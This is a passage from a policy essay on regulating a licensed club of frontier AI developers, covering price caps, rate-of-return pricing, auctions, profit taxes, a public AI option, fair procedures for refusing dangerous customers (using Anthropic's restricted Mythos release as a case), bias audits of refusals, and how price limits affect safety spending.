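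The evidence that companies respond to this incentive is mixed. *Regulation and Efficiency in the Electric Utility Industry* (Courville, 1974) found that American power companies used too much capital, but *An Empirical Examination of the Averch-Johnson Effect* (Boyes, 1976) found no such bias. One possible reason is that prices stay fixed between reviews, so a company can keep any savings until the next review. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Werner and Jarvis, 2022) found that American utilities expanded their rate base more when regulators allowed them a higher return on equity. Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* says the bias once helped to electrify the country, but now discourages utilities from using digital tools that could get more out of existing wires.

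Britain's energy regulator has reduced the bias toward capital spending since 2013 by treating a fixed share of all spending as capital, regardless of what the company buys. Under that rule, a licensed AI developer would earn the same return on a dollar of engineers' pay as on a dollar of chips.

Long commitments are harder to deal with. Anthropic expects about $448 billion of its commitments to fall due before the end of 2030, although much of its revenue comes from customers who have made no commitments in return, as Rubio-Licht (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*. If a regulator let a licensee recover such spending regardless of demand, customers would bear the risk instead of investors. The electricity company AEP Ohio faced a similar risk from data centres. Knowledge Problem reports that the company now requires large data centres to sign 12-year contracts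 and pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it. AEP later cut its forecast of their demand from about 30 gigawatts to 13. A licence could similarly make the largest buyers guarantee payment for the computing power they request, provided they may resell what they do not need, since the contracts would otherwise lock them in.

Average-cost prices also cause queues when chips are scarce. For the electricity grid, American Affairs proposes letting data centres bid for new capacity and using any surplus to lower other customers' bills. If the invented licensee auctioned a tenth of its tokens at $8 per million, it would collect $8 billion, enough to cut the price of the rest from $3.29 to $2.76 per million. Using the surplus this way would also stop the licensee's own products from outbidding everyone at no real cost, because their payments would reduce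 what other customers owe.

*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) calls cost-plus pricing simple and verifiable but advises against it because it reduces innovation. The choices described above make it hard to call cost-plus pricing simple. The paper favors monitoring whether a developer gives rivals worse service than its own products, but this would not help customers if the developer charged everyone too much.

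### Price caps

Under a price cap, the regulator sets a formula for several years ahead, usually letting prices rise each year by inflation minus X, where X reflects the productivity gain the regulator expects. The economist Stephen Littlechild proposed the method for British Telecom in 1983. The licensee's costs do not change the price until the next review, so it can keep what it saves until then. This gives it good reason to cut costs and less reason to buy unnecessary equipment.

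The difficulty for AI is choosing X. Suppose inflation is 3 per cent and the regulator sets X at 20, so the price must fall by 17 per cent a year while the cost of supplying a unit falls by 50 per cent.

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest permitted price | $10.00 | $8.30 | $6.89 |
| Unit cost | $8.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| Margin | $2.00 | $4.30 | $4.89 |

The price falls by almost a third in two years, so customers may think the cap is working well, but the licensee's margin grows from 20 to 71 per cent of the price. The regulator would have needed an X of 53 to keep the margin at 20 per cent. If it had chosen 53 and the unit cost had fallen by only a fifth, to $6.40, the licensee would have lost $1.40 on each unit in the first year.

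British Telecom's regulator set X at 3 in 1984 and had raised it to 7.5 by 1993, in an industry whose costs fell far more slowly than AI's. With inflation at 3 per cent, the tenfold yearly fall mentioned earlier in the price of a fixed level of AI ability would imply an X of 93. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* attributes to Epoch AI a median yearly fall of fiftyfold, which would imply an X of 101. Neither estimate of the fall in prices covers the newest models.

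A price cap that falls too slowly may still be better than none. In the model from *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), AI does the same work as skilled labour, and a monopolist's price settles at the skilled wage rather than at the cost of supply. Customers in such a market could not rely on falling costs to bring the price down.

Regulators can review the cap more often, but each review weakens the company's incentive to cut costs, because it expects to lose the savings. Littlechild ran into this problem as Britain's electricity regulator. In 1994 he set new caps for the regional distribution companies, and within months he reopened them after a takeover battle showed how much one company could afford to pay its shareholders. Vipra and Korinek warn that political pressure could push caps so low that developers invest too little or let quality decline. They also suggest letting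 the developer propose its own prices for approval, although the regulator would need the same cost information to judge them.

New models have no price from the year before, so a licensee could escape the cap every few months by releasing a model under a new name. Britain's telecoms regulator, Ofcom, dealt with a similar problem in 2018 by capping the wholesale price of one basic fibre broadband service from Openreach and leaving faster ones mostly uncapped. Customers could fall back on the capped service, which limited what Openreach could charge for the others.

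A frontier licence could cap the price of the previous model in the same way and leave the newest model's price uncapped for its first six months. If the older model does a job for $2 and the newest saves the customer $3 of checking, the licensee can charge at most $5 for the job on the newest model. The regulator would not have to guess the cost of a new model, and the licensee would still earn more by building a better one. The uncapped period has to be short because customers are least protected on tasks that the older model cannot do at all. The licensee would also have to keep the older model running, unless the safety authority ordered it withdrawn.

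### Whether rate regulation has lowered prices

In *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (1962), George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared electricity prices in American states with and without a regulatory commission between 1912 and 1937. After allowing for differences such as fuel costs and income, they found no clear sign that the commissions lowered prices. But many cities in the states without commissions controlled prices through local franchises, so the study partly compared one kind of regulation with another.

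Jarrell (1978), in *The Demand for State Regulation of the Electric Utility Industry*, found that the states that adopted commissions early had started with lower prices and profits than the others, and that both rose after regulation began. That fits Insull's campaign for regulation, which he expected to protect his business.

Airlines are a closer parallel to a closed club, because one American agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled both fares and entry. It admitted no new major airline between 1938 and 1978. It had no power over flights within a single state, and Levine (1965), in *Is Regulation Necessary?*, found that fares inside California were around half those on federally regulated routes of similar length. Since the regulated airlines could not compete on price, they spent part of the difference on flying more half-empty planes and serving better meals. Licensees with a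 generous regulated price might similarly spend the surplus on computing power. The Board also stopped airlines from cutting fares without permission. A licence should instead set only a maximum price, so that licensees can charge less.

A company can obey a price limit and still leave its customers little better off. After a 1992 law, American regulators ordered cable television companies to cut many of their prices by up to 17 per cent. *The Impact of the 1992 Cable Act on Household Demand and Welfare* (Crawford, 2000) found that households gained little, partly because companies changed which channels they included in each package. A licensed AI developer could similarly obey a price cap but make the capped model slower or less capable.

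The record of price caps is somewhat better. Mathios and Rogers (1989), in *The Impact of Alternative Forms of State Regulation of AT&T*, found lower long-distance prices in states that gave AT&T some freedom over pricing than in states that regulated its rate of return. But Ai and Sappington (2002), in *The Impact of State Incentive Regulation on the U.S. Telecommunications Industry*, found that price caps and similar schemes mainly sped up the modernisation of local networks and made little consistent difference to profits or to what households paid.

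A cap on one price may also raise another. Genakos and Valletti (2011), in *Testing the "Waterbed" Effect in Mobile Telephony*, studied limits on what mobile operators charged other companies to connect calls to the operators' customers. The limits cut those charges by about 10 per cent, but the operators' customers paid about 5 per cent more. This suggests that a cap on API prices could make the licensees' chatbot subscriptions more expensive. Downstream firms would still benefit, but consumers might pay for part of that benefit.

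These industries are an imperfect guide to AI because none of them replaced its main product twice a year. Still, their history suggests that regulators have more trouble setting prices when they also close the market, and that companies can easily evade a price limit if there is no quality standard.

### Auctioning the licences

Governments could also leave prices alone and take the rent, for example by auctioning the licences. In the earlier market with three licensees, each earned a rent of 100 if they competed and about 233 if they colluded. An auction could in principle collect all of it. But prices would stay at 40 with competition or 60 with collusion, because the amount a licensee paid for its licence doesn't change which price is most profitable.

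Auctions may favour the wrong companies, since a bidder that expects the club to collude can afford to offer more. A treasury that relies on the proceeds also gains from issuing fewer licences. The licences would be hard to value. Britain raised £22.5 billion from five mobile licences in 2000, but mobile internet use grew much more slowly than the bidders had hoped. If governments hold an auction, they should first exclude any bidder that fails the safety requirements and then sell short licences, so that a mistake does not last long.

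In *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968), Harold Demsetz proposed giving the licence to the company that promised customers the lowest price. Buyers would benefit directly, but only if the company kept its promise after winning. Williamson's *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* (1976) follows a cable franchise in Oakland, California, where the winner ran into delays and higher costs and persuaded the city to relax its terms. A frontier developer would have to promise prices for models it had not yet invented, so renegotiation would be almost certain.

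### Taxing excess profits

An excess-profits tax applies to profit above a normal return. If the three licensees colluded and earned a rent of 700, a 50 per cent tax would raise 350. The tax would not lower the price of 60 either, but the tax authority could calculate it from each licensee's total profit, without needing a cost for each model. The authority would still have to decide what return is normal and how much capital each licensee has invested.

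High tax rates encourage waste. At 90 per cent, a licensee that spends an extra $10 million on lavish offices gives up only $1 million of after-tax profit. The tax can also discourage risky investment if the government takes most of the gains and none of the losses. Norway, which taxes oil profits at 78 per cent, deals with this by refunding much of companies' losses. Under a similar scheme for AI, taxpayers would cover part of the cost of each failed training run, which would be hard to defend politically and could encourage larger runs.

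A government can avoid some of these effects by taxing profits that companies have already made. In 1997 Britain imposed a one-off tax on its privatised utilities. It valued each company at nine times its average yearly profit over roughly the first four years after privatisation, subtracted the price the state had sold it for, and took 23 per cent of the difference. The tax raised about £5.2 billion. It could not change decisions the companies had already made, but investors who expect another such tax will demand a higher return.

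In a multinational club, the tax revenue might also go to the wrong country. A Japanese firm that overpays an American licensee gains nothing when the United States taxes the licensee's profit. The governments would have to agree to share the revenue, perhaps according to where customers are.

### A public option

In a public option, the state sells the service itself, alongside private companies. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) argues for public AI on security grounds, and "After the AI Crash", the March paper from Vanderbilt University, proposes turning stranded data centres into a public cloud. A public cloud would lower the cost of computing power, but it would not by itself give downstream firms an alternative to the licensees' models, because someone would still have to train that alternative.

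Unlike an auction or a tax, a public model could bring prices down. If it were priced at 45, it would limit what colluding licensees could charge, as the open-weight model did in the earlier example. The state could also keep the weights secret and monitor the model's use, so a public model could replace open-weight models if governments ban them for safety reasons. It would not have to match the frontier, but a weaker model would do less to limit the price of the licensees' newest models.

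A public developer would need tens of billions of dollars and staff whom the licensees also want to hire, or it would have to buy technology from the companies it was meant to keep in check. Economic Security Project's *Public Options* lists state capacity and dependence on corporations among the trade-offs. A public developer at the frontier would also be one more place from which a dangerous model could escape, and the government that owned it might be reluctant to enforce safety rules against it.

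Franklin Roosevelt wanted the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity producer that Congress created in 1933, to serve as a "yardstick" for the prices of private power companies. The companies objected that the comparison was unfair because the Authority had cheap public capital and tax advantages. A public AI developer should therefore publish its full costs, including a commercial return on the state's money, so that everyone can see whether its low price comes from efficiency or from a subsidy.

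## Refusing dangerous customers without excluding rivals

The lower a regulator keeps the wholesale price, the more a licensee can gain by not serving a rival. The licensee cannot recover the lost retail profit by charging the rival more, but it can refuse service by classifying the rival as a security risk.

Sometimes a rival really will be a dangerous customer. A duty to serve all comers must not force a licensee to supply a fraud ring, or to give everyone a powerful hacking tool at the same time. Safety controls depend on refusing some customers, making others wait and reserving some abilities for those who have passed extra checks, but a licensee can also use any of these measures to hurt a competitor.

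Even an honest licensee will sometimes admit a dangerous customer or refuse a harmless one. Suppose 10,000 firms apply to use a model with strong hacking abilities, and 10 of them would misuse it. The licensee's checks catch 9 of those 10 but also reject 2 per cent of the harmless firms, or about 200. An appeal might then clear nine tenths of those harmless firms and, by mistake, one of the dangerous ones. Only 20 harmless firms would stay shut out, but 2 dangerous firms would get in instead of 1. Allowing appeals is probably worthwhile if the worst those firms could do is commit fraud, but far too dangerous if they could make a biological weapon. In that case, the licensee should offer doubtful applicants a weaker version of the model instead.

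### Who got Claude Mythos first

The best current example of restricted access comes from the open market. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Nolan (2026) reported the company's concern that the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic instead offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool.

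Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits.

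Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all invested in Anthropic, according to Ramzanali and Rajan. A neutral official would probably still have chosen them, because much of the world depends on their products, although the choice looks like favouritism. Google also competes with Anthropic in building models.

Outsiders could not apply for access, which was "invitation-only" with no self-serve sign-up, according to Anthropic's documentation as quoted by WaveSpeed, a technology vendor's blog. Because an invitation-only scheme generates no refusals, an excluded firm has no decision to challenge and an auditor has nothing to count.

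Anthropic explained its choice of partners more fully when it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries on 2 June. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states the common criterion that a successful attack on a partner's code could be catastrophic. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet security requirements.

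This criterion measures how much good a partner could do with the model, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the partner would be. A security firm with 50 clients might be trustworthy and still fail to qualify. Ranking applicants by benefit is reasonable as long as each extra user adds some risk of a leak, but it will nearly always put large companies first. A licence could allow this rationing if the licensee published the ranking rule and the conditions for giving everyone else access.

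### The complaints, and how access widened

Singh argued on ProMarket, the University of Chicago's antitrust site, that Glasswing gave large companies a head start. Google could secure its browser before rival browser makers could secure theirs, and CrowdStrike got the model before smaller security firms did. Singh also thought the project might break section 1 of the Sherman Act, because the partners shared information and outsiders could not join.

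The Sherman Act argument is the weaker of the two because it would need evidence that the partners agreed among themselves whom to leave out. Anthropic's own account suggests that Anthropic chose, and American law rarely stops one company from picking its customers. The head-start complaint does not depend on any agreement, and a non-discrimination duty covering model versions would address it directly.

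Singh also warned that safety can be a pretext, recalling that OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous and that the large-scale harm it feared never came. The evidence of danger is much stronger for Mythos. Anthropic reported that by early June, Glasswing's partners had used it to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws.

Banks complained too. JPMorgan was a launch partner, and Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley also had access, according to *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes*, a Reuters report in ARY News. In April, *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (Sims, Azhar and Bautzer, 2026) described the rest of the industry as trying to catch up. GARP (2026), a professional body for risk managers, quotes the US Federal Reserve's vice chair as saying that "banks of all sizes" were concerned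 about access.

Competition between developers solved part of the problem. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said British banks' lack of access was very important but pointed out that Mythos was not the only model available. CX Today reports that OpenAI gave nine major British banks access to its security model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. OpenAI also shared that model with EU authorities days before Anthropic kept them out of Mythos, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. In a club of three licensees, a firm turned away by one could hope for similar help only if the other two used different criteria.

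Access to this class of model then widened. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, said that safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. The full-strength versions stayed restricted, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5 and 5.1 also went only to small groups of vetted organisations.

A week before the Fable release, Anthropic wrote that no developer it knew of had safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level abilities generally. The two announcements are compatible, since a filter that diverts every doubtful request does not have to be precise. But a firm outside Glasswing could not have known from the first announcement that a version would be released a week later. A licence should require a developer to tell the regulator what evidence would end a restriction, and to report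 on its progress every month or two.

Governments can leave customers just as badly informed. An American export order interrupted access to both models in June. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported on 1 July that officials had lifted the order without ever telling Anthropic the reason. The EU's cybersecurity agency had been about to join Glasswing at the start of June but was still waiting in July. Euronews reported the EU's access in September, in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The safety authority, like the licensees, should therefore have a duty to give reasons.

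### What the competition authorities said

American competition officials spoke in general terms about cooperation between AI companies. Nine days after the Glasswing announcement, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said his staff discussed information-sharing and collaboration in AI "every single day". He was open to new approaches but intended to keep acting against unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

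By September, officials were reacting to the laboratories' request for an antitrust exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and an exemption. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, another senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. None of these remarks was a ruling on Glasswing.

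Singh suggested that companies ask for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. The letter could limit how long the partners had exclusive access and stop them from using the model to improve their commercial products. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the department quickly issued several letters to companies cooperating on medical supplies. It restarted the programme on 8 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Return of the DOJ Antitrust Division’s Business Review Letters* (2026). But companies have to ask for a letter, and it covers only American antitrust law. A licence could impose the same limits on every restricted release from the start.

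### A drafting error in the sample statute

The sample statute that Ramzanali and Rajan wrote for Congress contains three security exceptions, under which nothing in the section "shall be construed to require" a provider to do certain things.

A provider need not give access to an organisation that a foreign adversary controls or that appears on certain government lists, such as sanctions lists. It also need not obstruct good-faith compliance with a law, warrant or court order. Both exceptions make sense, because a strict non-discrimination rule might otherwise require these things. The second exception would also protect a licensee following an order from the safety authority.

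The third clause is different. Read with the opening, it provides that the statute does not require a provider to guard against fraud and other illegal activity or to deal with security incidents, but nothing else in the statute would have required that. The clause does not give a provider the permission it needs to refuse service to protect against such activity.

This is almost certainly a slip. Elsewhere, Ramzanali and Rajan accept that a provider may refuse terrorists and criminals and may slow down spammers, and they call for exceptions covering misuse that creates fraud or security risks. The wording resembles a common clause in American privacy laws, but it has "require" where those laws have "restrict", which defeats the clause's purpose. Virginia's law, for example, says that nothing in it restricts a company's ability to protect against malicious or illegal activity.

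A provider could still argue that cutting off a suspected fraudster is not "unjust or unreasonable", or that a fraudster and an honest firm are not similarly situated. But it might have to win that argument in court, and a cautious lawyer might advise it to keep serving the customer in the meantime.

The exception for listed organisations doesn't fill the gap, because a fraud ring that registered a company last week will not be on any list. The exception is also too broad, because the statute uses the definition of foreign control from the 2024 law aimed at TikTok, under which a 20 per cent stake can be enough. A licensee could therefore drop a competing start-up that had sold a fifth of its shares to Chinese investors, without showing that the start-up was dangerous.

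Changing "require" to "prohibit" would correct the slip but create a loophole, since a licensee could describe almost any refusal as protection against misuse. A better clause would attach conditions:

> This section does not prohibit a provider from refusing, delaying, limiting or suspending access where this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious misuse, model theft or a security incident. The measure must be no broader than that purpose requires and follow published criteria that the provider applies equally to its own products and affiliates. The provider must prove that it has met these conditions.

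The provider should bear the burden of proof because it holds the evidence. The same clause should replace the automatic exception for foreign ownership, unless sanctions or export law already forbids the sale.

### The comparison with network management

American net neutrality rules had to solve a similar problem. The FCC's 2015 and 2024 versions barred internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic, with an exception for "reasonable network management". A practice qualified only if its justification was mainly technical and it was "primarily used for and tailored to achieving a legitimate network management purpose". A separate clause left providers free to make reasonable efforts to deal with unlawful activity, a permission missing from the sample statute. A federal appeals court struck down the 2024 rules in January 2025 because it found that the FCC lacked authority over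 broadband, not because of the exception.

Comcast's interference with file sharing shows how a tailoring test can expose a pretext. Comcast said it was relieving congestion, but in 2008 the FCC found that it had slowed file sharing at times and in places without congestion, while leaving alone customers who used just as much capacity for other things. A regulator could likewise compare a licensee's stated reason with its conduct if the licensee cited hacking risk to refuse a rival security firm but sold a similar service to customers whose identity it had never checked.

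The test is harder to apply to AI. Engineers can measure congestion afterwards, but nobody can observe what a refused customer would have done with the model. The evidence for a refusal may also be secret, or so detailed that disclosing it would show a criminal how to avoid being refused next time. A licence therefore needs rules on how a licensee decides to refuse a customer, as well as a standard for judging the refusal.

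### Banks that refuse their competitors

Banking offers a closer precedent for those rules, because banks must guard against money laundering and some of their customers compete with them. In 2011 three Spanish banks closed the accounts of Safe Interenvíos, a company that transferred money abroad, after it declined to give them information about its own customers. The banks sold money transfers too, so the company sued them for unfair competition. In 2016 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that banks could apply extra checks to such a company if the checks were proportionate to the risk. It also objected to treating every foreign transfer as high-risk without any chance to show that a particular transfer was not.

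An EU directive adopted in 2015 requires banks to serve payment companies on objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate terms, and to give the regulator reasons for every refusal. But in 2022 the European Banking Authority was still reporting unwarranted refusals. One weakness is that the directive gives a company that loses its account no quick appeal.

### A procedure for refusing customers

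A frontier licence could entitle a downstream firm to reasons for a refusal and an appeal against it. First, the licensee would have to publish its criteria, listing the uses that need extra checks and the evidence an applicant must supply, such as the identity of its owners, its security arrangements and proof that it is authorised to test the systems it wants to scan. Anyone could apply, even during a restricted release.

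The criteria should also allow intermediate levels of access. Anthropic planned something like this in June, when it proposed expanding a verification programme to give many more organisations Mythos-class abilities for specific defensive tasks. A small security firm might get a version that logs every request and scans only code the firm has permission to test. The licensee should have to consider such limits before refusing a customer outright.

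During a restricted release, the licensee's own commercial teams should face the same restriction as outside firms. Anthropic's practice was consistent with this rule in at least one case, where its code-scanning product, Claude Security, used publicly available models such as Opus 4.8.

A safety unit with no sales targets should decide each application, and the company's product and sales staff should not see it. Safe Interenvíos had good reason not to give customer information to banks that wanted the same customers. The safety staff still work for the company's shareholders, so someone outside the company has to be able to overturn their decisions.

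| Stage | Who decides | Suggested time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary application | Licensee's safety unit | 10 working days |
| Application for hazardous abilities | Licensee's safety unit | 20 working days |
| Appeal against refusal | Cleared outside reviewer | 15 working days |
| Emergency suspension | Safety unit | Immediate, with reasons within 2 working days |
| Review of a suspension | Cleared outside reviewer | 10 working days |

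Even with these limits, a mistaken refusal could last seven weeks, more than a quarter of the six months that a frontier model may be the main product. If the licensee misses a deadline, the case should go straight to the reviewer and the licensee should pay a fine. Access should never begin automatically, because an overloaded safety unit would then let dangerous customers in.

A licensee that refuses an applicant must explain in writing which criterion the applicant failed and what would change the decision. It can put sensitive evidence in a confidential annex. American law has a precedent for this division. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

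The reviewer would need a security clearance to read the annex, enough technical knowledge to judge it, and no financial interest in any licensee. The safety authority could appoint a small panel and charge the cost to the licensees in proportion to their revenue. A reviewer could uphold the refusal or order access, with or without conditions, but could not override a restriction that the safety authority had imposed on everyone.

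A refused applicant should not get access while its appeal is pending, because nothing can undo a cyberattack. In a price dispute, by contrast, supply should continue, because a refund can correct a wrong price. An abrupt cut-off could destroy an existing customer's business, so the licensee should be able to suspend existing customers without notice only when it has evidence of serious harm that is under way or imminent. It should also suspend as little as possible. If one employee at a downstream firm is using an account to attack a hospital, the licensee can usually block that account without shutting off the whole firm.

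Licensees already have a reason to refuse too often, because admitting a dangerous customer will bring wide publicity, while refusing a harmless firm usually draws a complaint only from that firm. Heavy fines for every wrongful refusal would counter that, but might also lead licensees to admit customers they suspect are dangerous. The licence could reserve fines and damages for refusals that ignored the published criteria or had a commercial motive, and leave the reviewer to correct honest mistakes.

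### Resellers and shared blacklists

The same duties have to apply when a cloud marketplace or another reseller sells the model, or a refused customer will buy it there. The reseller's contract should require it to use the licensee's published criteria, keep records of its refusals and accept the same appeals. A reseller may serve thousands of users, so the licensee should suspend the user who caused the problem and cut off the reseller only if it repeatedly fails to carry out its checks.

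A dangerous customer could also try each licensee in turn. To guard against this, licensees could exchange warning signs, such as a payment card linked to several fraudulent accounts, while each made its own decision about the customer. This would be safer than a shared blacklist. If all the licensees relied on a blacklist, one company's mistake or malice would exclude a firm from every frontier model, and the list would make it easy to organise a boycott. Singh points to plans for an American centre, under the Department of Homeland Security, where AI companies could exchange threat information under supervision. Only the safety authority should be able to bar a customer from the whole club, after confirming the misuse and hearing the customer's reply.

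### Checking refusals for bias

A single appeal may not reveal a pattern, so the regulator should also compare how a licensee treats independent applicants and its affiliates. Suppose that over a year a licensee refuses 40 of 1,000 independent applicants, or 4 per cent, and 5 of 500 affiliated ones, or 1 per cent. Across all 1,500 applicants the refusal rate is 3 per cent. To see whether the gap could easily be chance, the regulator divides it by its standard error:

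z = (0.04 − 0.01) ÷ √(0.03 × 0.97 × (1/1,000 + 1/500)) ≈ 3.2

If both groups had the same chance of refusal, a gap this large in either direction would appear in only about one audit in 750. American courts have treated differences of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious in jury selection and hiring cases. The regulator should therefore require an explanation.

The result does not prove bias, because the two groups may have asked for different things. The figures could look like this:

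| | Independent applicants refused | Affiliated applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary uses | 0 of 600 | 0 of 450 |
| Security testing | 40 of 400 | 5 of 50 |
| All uses | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 5 of 500 (1%) |

Here the licensee refuses exactly a tenth of the applicants for security testing among both affiliates and independent firms. Independent firms have a higher overall refusal rate because they apply for that use much more often. Affiliates may also have passed security checks before the licensee invested in them, which would be a legitimate reason to refuse them less often.

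This explanation may conceal bias, because the licensee decides which requests count as security testing and might class the same work as ordinary when an affiliate does it. The regulator can check by removing names and owners from a sample of files and asking cleared reviewers to classify and decide each one again. If the reviewers admit most of the independent firms that the licensee refused, and refuse several affiliates that it admitted, the case for bias becomes much stronger.

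Small schemes need this file review from the start. With 8 refusals among 200 independent applicants and 1 among 100 affiliates, the refusal rates are the same as before, but z falls to about 1.4 and the gap could easily be chance. Glasswing had roughly 200 participants after its June expansion, so even if Anthropic had taken applications and recorded its refusals, an audit that counted them might have missed a bias of this size.

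The audit should cover waiting times and conditions of access as well as refusals. A licensee could approve every applicant but take two days to approve its affiliates and two months to approve everyone else. Its affiliates could then have a model to themselves for a third of its commercial life, and an audit of refusals alone would not detect it.

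## How price limits affect spending on safety

Checking customers, hearing appeals and watching for misuse cost money, and a price limit cuts the profit that could pay for them. Opponents of price limits can therefore argue that profits above the competitive level make licensees safer. The counterargument is that a company sheltered from competition can keep the money instead of spending it on safety. No government has yet limited the price of a frontier model, so the evidence comes from banks, nuclear plants, electricity networks and a gas pipeline.

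### What a licensee has to lose

The value of a licence that keeps out rivals comes from the rents its owner expects to earn while holding it. Economists who study banks call this charter value. It could improve safety by providing money for safety work and by giving the company more to lose from an accident.

Losing profit to price limits affects a company's safety spending less than it might seem. A company spends on safety when it expects the spending to pay off or when the law requires it, and spare cash doesn't give it either reason. Cash matters mainly to a company that cannot raise more, and Anthropic still holds about $131 billion from its investors.

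A better argument is that a price cap weakens the incentive to spend on safety because it leaves a licensee with less to lose if an accident ends its licence. Suppose a licensee has $15 billion of investment not yet recovered from customers and expects future rents worth $25 billion today. Losing the licence would destroy all $40 billion. A monitoring system costing $300 million a year would reduce the yearly chance of such an accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. That reduction is worth 1 per cent of $40 billion, or $400 million a year, so the owners buy the system. If a price cap removes all the rent, only $15 billion is at stake. The system is then worth only $150 million a year to the owners, so they don't buy it.

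But rents give the owners only part of the incentive they should have. If the accident would also do $200 billion of damage to other people, the system is worth a further $2 billion a year to those people. Even with its rents intact, the licensee would reject an equally effective system that cost $500 million. It would also reject the $300 million system if it expected governments to revoke its licence after only half of such accidents. Governments might well hesitate to revoke a licence when the club has only three members and hospitals and banks depend on each of them.

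A licensee whose prices are capped at a level that allows a normal return still has its unrecovered investment to lose, which gives it a reason to spend on safety. Debt weakens this incentive. If lenders supplied $10 billion of a $15 billion investment, the owners would be risking only $5 billion of their own money. Limiting how much licensees may borrow would preserve some of the incentive without making customers pay for profits above a normal return.

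### Banks with valuable charters

The best-known test of charter value is Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990). American banks all paid the same rate for deposit insurance regardless of risk, and insured depositors had little reason to care what a bank did with their money. Banks could therefore gamble at the insurer's expense, yet serious problems appeared only in the early 1980s. Keeley argued that limits on competition had made charters too valuable to risk losing, until growing competition eroded their value.

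Keeley studied large American banking companies. *Sources of Bank Charter Values* describes the measure of charter value as the market value of a bank's assets divided by their book value. Banks with lower ratios held less capital to absorb losses and paid more to borrow from uninsured depositors, which suggests those depositors thought them riskier.

González, in *Bank Regulation and Risk-Taking Incentives*, compared 251 banks in 36 countries and found that banks in countries with stricter regulation tended to have lower charter values and take more risks. The comparison controlled for deposit insurance and how well each country enforced contracts. But governments may regulate more strictly where banks are already in trouble, so the regulation may not have caused the risk-taking.

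Other research on banks is mixed. In 2005 the economists John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló pointed out that a bank with market power charges its borrowers more, which can push them into riskier projects. High prices for licensed models could similarly push customers towards open-weight models that nobody monitors.

The banking evidence gives some support to the fear that a severe price cap would make licensees less careful. Like insured banks, AI developers could cause far more damage in a catastrophe than they could pay for. But charter value restrains a bank partly because its owners expect regulators to close it if it becomes insolvent, as they routinely do. For the same restraint to work on an AI licensee, it would need to believe that governments were equally willing to close it.

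### Nuclear plants that left price regulation

Around 2001, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that had to sell their electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would skimp on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares changes in safety at these reactors with changes at those that stayed under price regulation, so that nationwide trends would not distort the result.

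The reactors that left price regulation had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The same change of ownership raised the plants' output by 10 percentage points, a gain that *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) confirmed. Hausman suggests the two results have the same cause. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so an owner selling at market prices loses a great deal of profit whenever a safety problem shuts it down. A utility whose prices follow its costs may lose much less.

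The safety result is disputed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors of data and method and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns, which was statistically insignificant both in data from before 2008 and when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in a *Comment* (2019). Evidence from other countries does not settle the matter. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, cites a finding that forced outages fell by 25 per cent at coal plants that Indian states moved to separate state-owned companies, but forced outages at coal plants are a measure of reliability, not reactor safety. American reactors probably did not become less safe when they left price regulation, but it is uncertain whether they became safer.

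If Hausman's explanation is right, the form of a price rule may matter as much as the profit it allows. In the earlier cost-of-service example, a licensee charged $3.29 per million tokens and spent $1.80 on serving them. It would lose $1.49 on every million tokens it could not sell during a safety suspension, unless the regulator let it raise later prices to make up the loss. The licence should rule out such increases when the licensee's negligence caused the suspension, but not when the licensee reported the danger and withdrew the model itself.

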